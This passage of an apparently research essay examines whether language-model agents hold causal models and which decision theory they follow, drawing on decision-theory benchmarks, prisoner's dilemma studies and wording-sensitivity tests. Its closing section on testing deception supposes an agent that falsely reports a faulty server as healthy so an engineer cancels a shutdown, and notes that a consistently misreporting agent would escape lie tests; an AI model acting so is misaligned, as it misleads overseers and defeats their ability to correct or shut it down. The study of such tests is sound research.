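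These were single prompts about famous puzzles, so the models may have repeated published answers. Another question in the same test makes this less certain. The researcher reduced the million to $1,001, which makes taking both boxes better on average, even by evidential reasoning, unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Grok each calculated an average payoff of about $990 for one box and $1,010 for both. DeepSeek switched to both boxes, but Grok still took one. Grok either followed a principle other than expected value or didn't act on its own calculation.

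Opus 4.7 also made at least one choice that neither theory seems to support. On a DTBench question with the same structure as the Smoking Lesion, it chose the equivalent of not smoking. DTBench's builders think that evidential decision theory with the tickle defence and functional decision theory both recommend smoking. This is only one question, but the question resembles the server failure more closely than Newcomb's problem does.

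Games between similar agents show the rule at work in choices. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players each get 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. Defecting is worth one more point whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory recommends it. If the other player makes the same choice with probability s, the evidential values are

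- Cooperate: s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1
- Defect: 2(1 − s) = 2 − 2s

and cooperating is better when s is above 0.75.

Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar the other player was to them. Six always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, which fits the causal rule. GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity but not at all at 100%, which fits neither rule. Each figure is based on ten answers.

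Training can change the rule an agent uses to make decisions. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (August 2026), researchers trained Kimi K2.6 by reinforcement learning on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. They scored each attempt by how it would do against the other attempts in its group, which rewards defection. After training, 24 answers to DTBench's attitude questions moved from evidential to causal, and two moved the other way. The training taught the model no new facts about what causes what, so a change in an agent's choices doesn't have to come from a change in its causal model.

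### Losing track of the data

An agent may know that it should adjust for severity but miscount the rows, forget a result or never try the right combination of controls. If so, supplying the missing calculation, record or experiment should improve its choices. Several results fit this prediction. Astra, Opus and Qwen repaired more ACED systems when they could see their full history, running code helped o4-mini analyse confounded data, and GPT-5-mini predicted better in CausaLab after well-chosen interventions.

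The help must not reveal the causal step, though. If a tester gives the agent recovery rates for each level of severity, the agent no longer has to do the arithmetic, but it also gets a hint that severity matters. It would be safer to supply those rates, the overall averages, and the share of faults at each level, and let the agent decide which to use. If it then restarts the servers in version A and leaves them alone in version B, its original failure probably came from the arithmetic.

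The direction of the mistakes also helps identify their cause. Arithmetic errors should make restarting look too good in some logs and too bad in others. If an agent makes the same mistake in 20 logs with different numbers, always in the direction of the correlation, arithmetic is an unlikely cause.

### Does the model survive a change of wording?

An agent may also build a different causal model each time it reads a description. This would look like a failure to act on beliefs if the tester asked for predictions in one wording and choices in another, but the predictions and choices should agree when the wording is the same.

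Smolin and Wilder tested three wordings of the same decision. In one, the model had to act if the probability was above 1/3. In another, a missed case counted twice as heavily as a false alarm. In the third, a bet gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. All three imply the same threshold for anyone who maximises the expected result. Weaker models used different thresholds for different wordings, often requiring a higher probability to bet. These differences were largely absent in the strongest models.

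Wording can affect the answers of even a recent model such as Kimi. After the training on prisoner's dilemmas, Kimi answered in 18 of 20 attempts that cooperating with a copy is irrational, up from none before. When asked whether LessWrong, a web forum whose members often defend such cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it answered no in all 20 attempts. Some of Kundu and colleagues' models also cooperated less when the prompt described how much the players differed instead of how similar they were.

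A model's own reasoning can also change its beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Okcu and colleagues inserted one sentence into gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, stating that its second-choice move was correct, and the model usually switched to that move. It switched in 62.5% of cases even when it had given its original choice a probability of at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

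Testers should therefore ask for an agent's predictions in the same conversation as its choice, or after the same reasoning. But if they ask for the predictions first, calculating the recovery rates may lead the agent to a choice it wouldn't otherwise have made. Testers can avoid this by copying the conversation just before the choice, then asking one copy to predict and the other to act.

### Do failures count against having a causal model?

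Such failures do not show, under Richens and Everitt's theorem, that an agent lacks a causal model. The theorem shows that very low regret implies a causal model, but not that high regret rules one out. A sceptic could still argue that an agent with a causal model should be able to answer questions about any intervention on the model's variables, so an agent that gets only some of them right may just have a collection of habits.

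The objection also depends on what it means to have a belief. Smolin and Wilder quote the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who describe the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming it is rational and has them makes its actions predictable enough. On this view, a failure counts against attributing a causal model only if it makes the agent harder to predict. The agent that relied on the correlation in the checkout example was wrong but predictable, and the best description of it includes a false belief about the search page. The sceptic has a stronger case against an agent whose choices change with every rewording, because no single model predicts those choices.

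A more moderate view is that language models have partial causal models, which cover some links and some kinds of system but not others. The models fine-tuned on an invented world fit this view, since they learned individual rules but struggled to combine them. The ACED results also fit, since Astra repaired most of the systems where only one setting reached the hidden cause but almost none of those with two competing causes.

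If every failure only shows that the agent's causal knowledge covers a little less than assumed, no result could count against this view. Testers should therefore specify in advance which situations the agent's causal model covers. For example, suppose an agent knows that restarts free memory and that free memory helps servers recover. If it still restarts a server whose memory will be freed anyway, it either can't combine the two facts or doesn't use them when choosing.

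A third view is that people make similar errors, but nobody concludes from this that people lack causal models. The students Waldmann and Hagmayer tested didn't fully separate seeing from doing, and adults share language models' preference for OR rules. On inconsistency, Smolin and Wilder note that people also struggle to turn vague beliefs into exact numbers or actions.

This is a good reason not to require perfection, but a weaker reason to attribute causal models to language-model agents, because we have far more evidence about people than their answers on such tests. Similar errors can also have different causes, and many of the agents' errors are unlike people's. In one study, most models were better than students at adjusting for a second possible cause, while GPT-5.2 could go from always right to almost always wrong on a CLadder question when one word was removed.

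The leading language models are best described as having patchy causal models. They succeed too often when correlations are misleading to have none, but their success varies so much with the type of system and the wording that one good result can't support a general claim.

### Tests of intention and deception

Suppose an agent tells an engineer that a faulty server is healthy, and the engineer cancels a planned shutdown. To conclude that the agent meant to deceive, an investigator must show that it believed the server was faulty, expected the engineer to believe its report, and expected that belief to prevent the shutdown. On the patchy view, the agent may have some of these beliefs but not others, so the investigator should test each one separately, in the situation where the agent made the report.

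If the sceptic is right, the agent can't intend to deceive anyone, but it could still be dangerous. It might have learned that reports of healthy servers go along with fewer shutdowns, and produce such reports without any expectation about how the engineer will respond. An investigator would then need a definition of deception based on results, because an agent with no intention to deceive could still mislead people often.

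If agents are inconsistent in the way people are, a single contradiction between a statement and a belief is weak evidence of a lie. Smolin and Wilder point out that MASK, a test of lying in language models, assumes that researchers can elicit a model's beliefs and compare its statements with them. If a model says in one conversation that a server is faulty and in another that it's healthy, it may be lying, or its belief may have changed with the wording. Repeating both questions in several wordings would help distinguish the two, but it wouldn't expose an agent that consistently misreports its beliefs, which is the case that matters most in a test for deception.

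An agent's decision rule can also mislead the guarantee test based on Ward and colleagues' definition of intention. Suppose an evidential agent cooperates with a copy of itself because its cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. If the tester guarantees that the copy will cooperate, the agent switches to defecting, which earns it 2 points instead of 1. This switch suggests that it had been cooperating to make the copy cooperate, even if it knows that its choice has no effect on the copy. The tester would also have to ask what the agent thinks its action causes.
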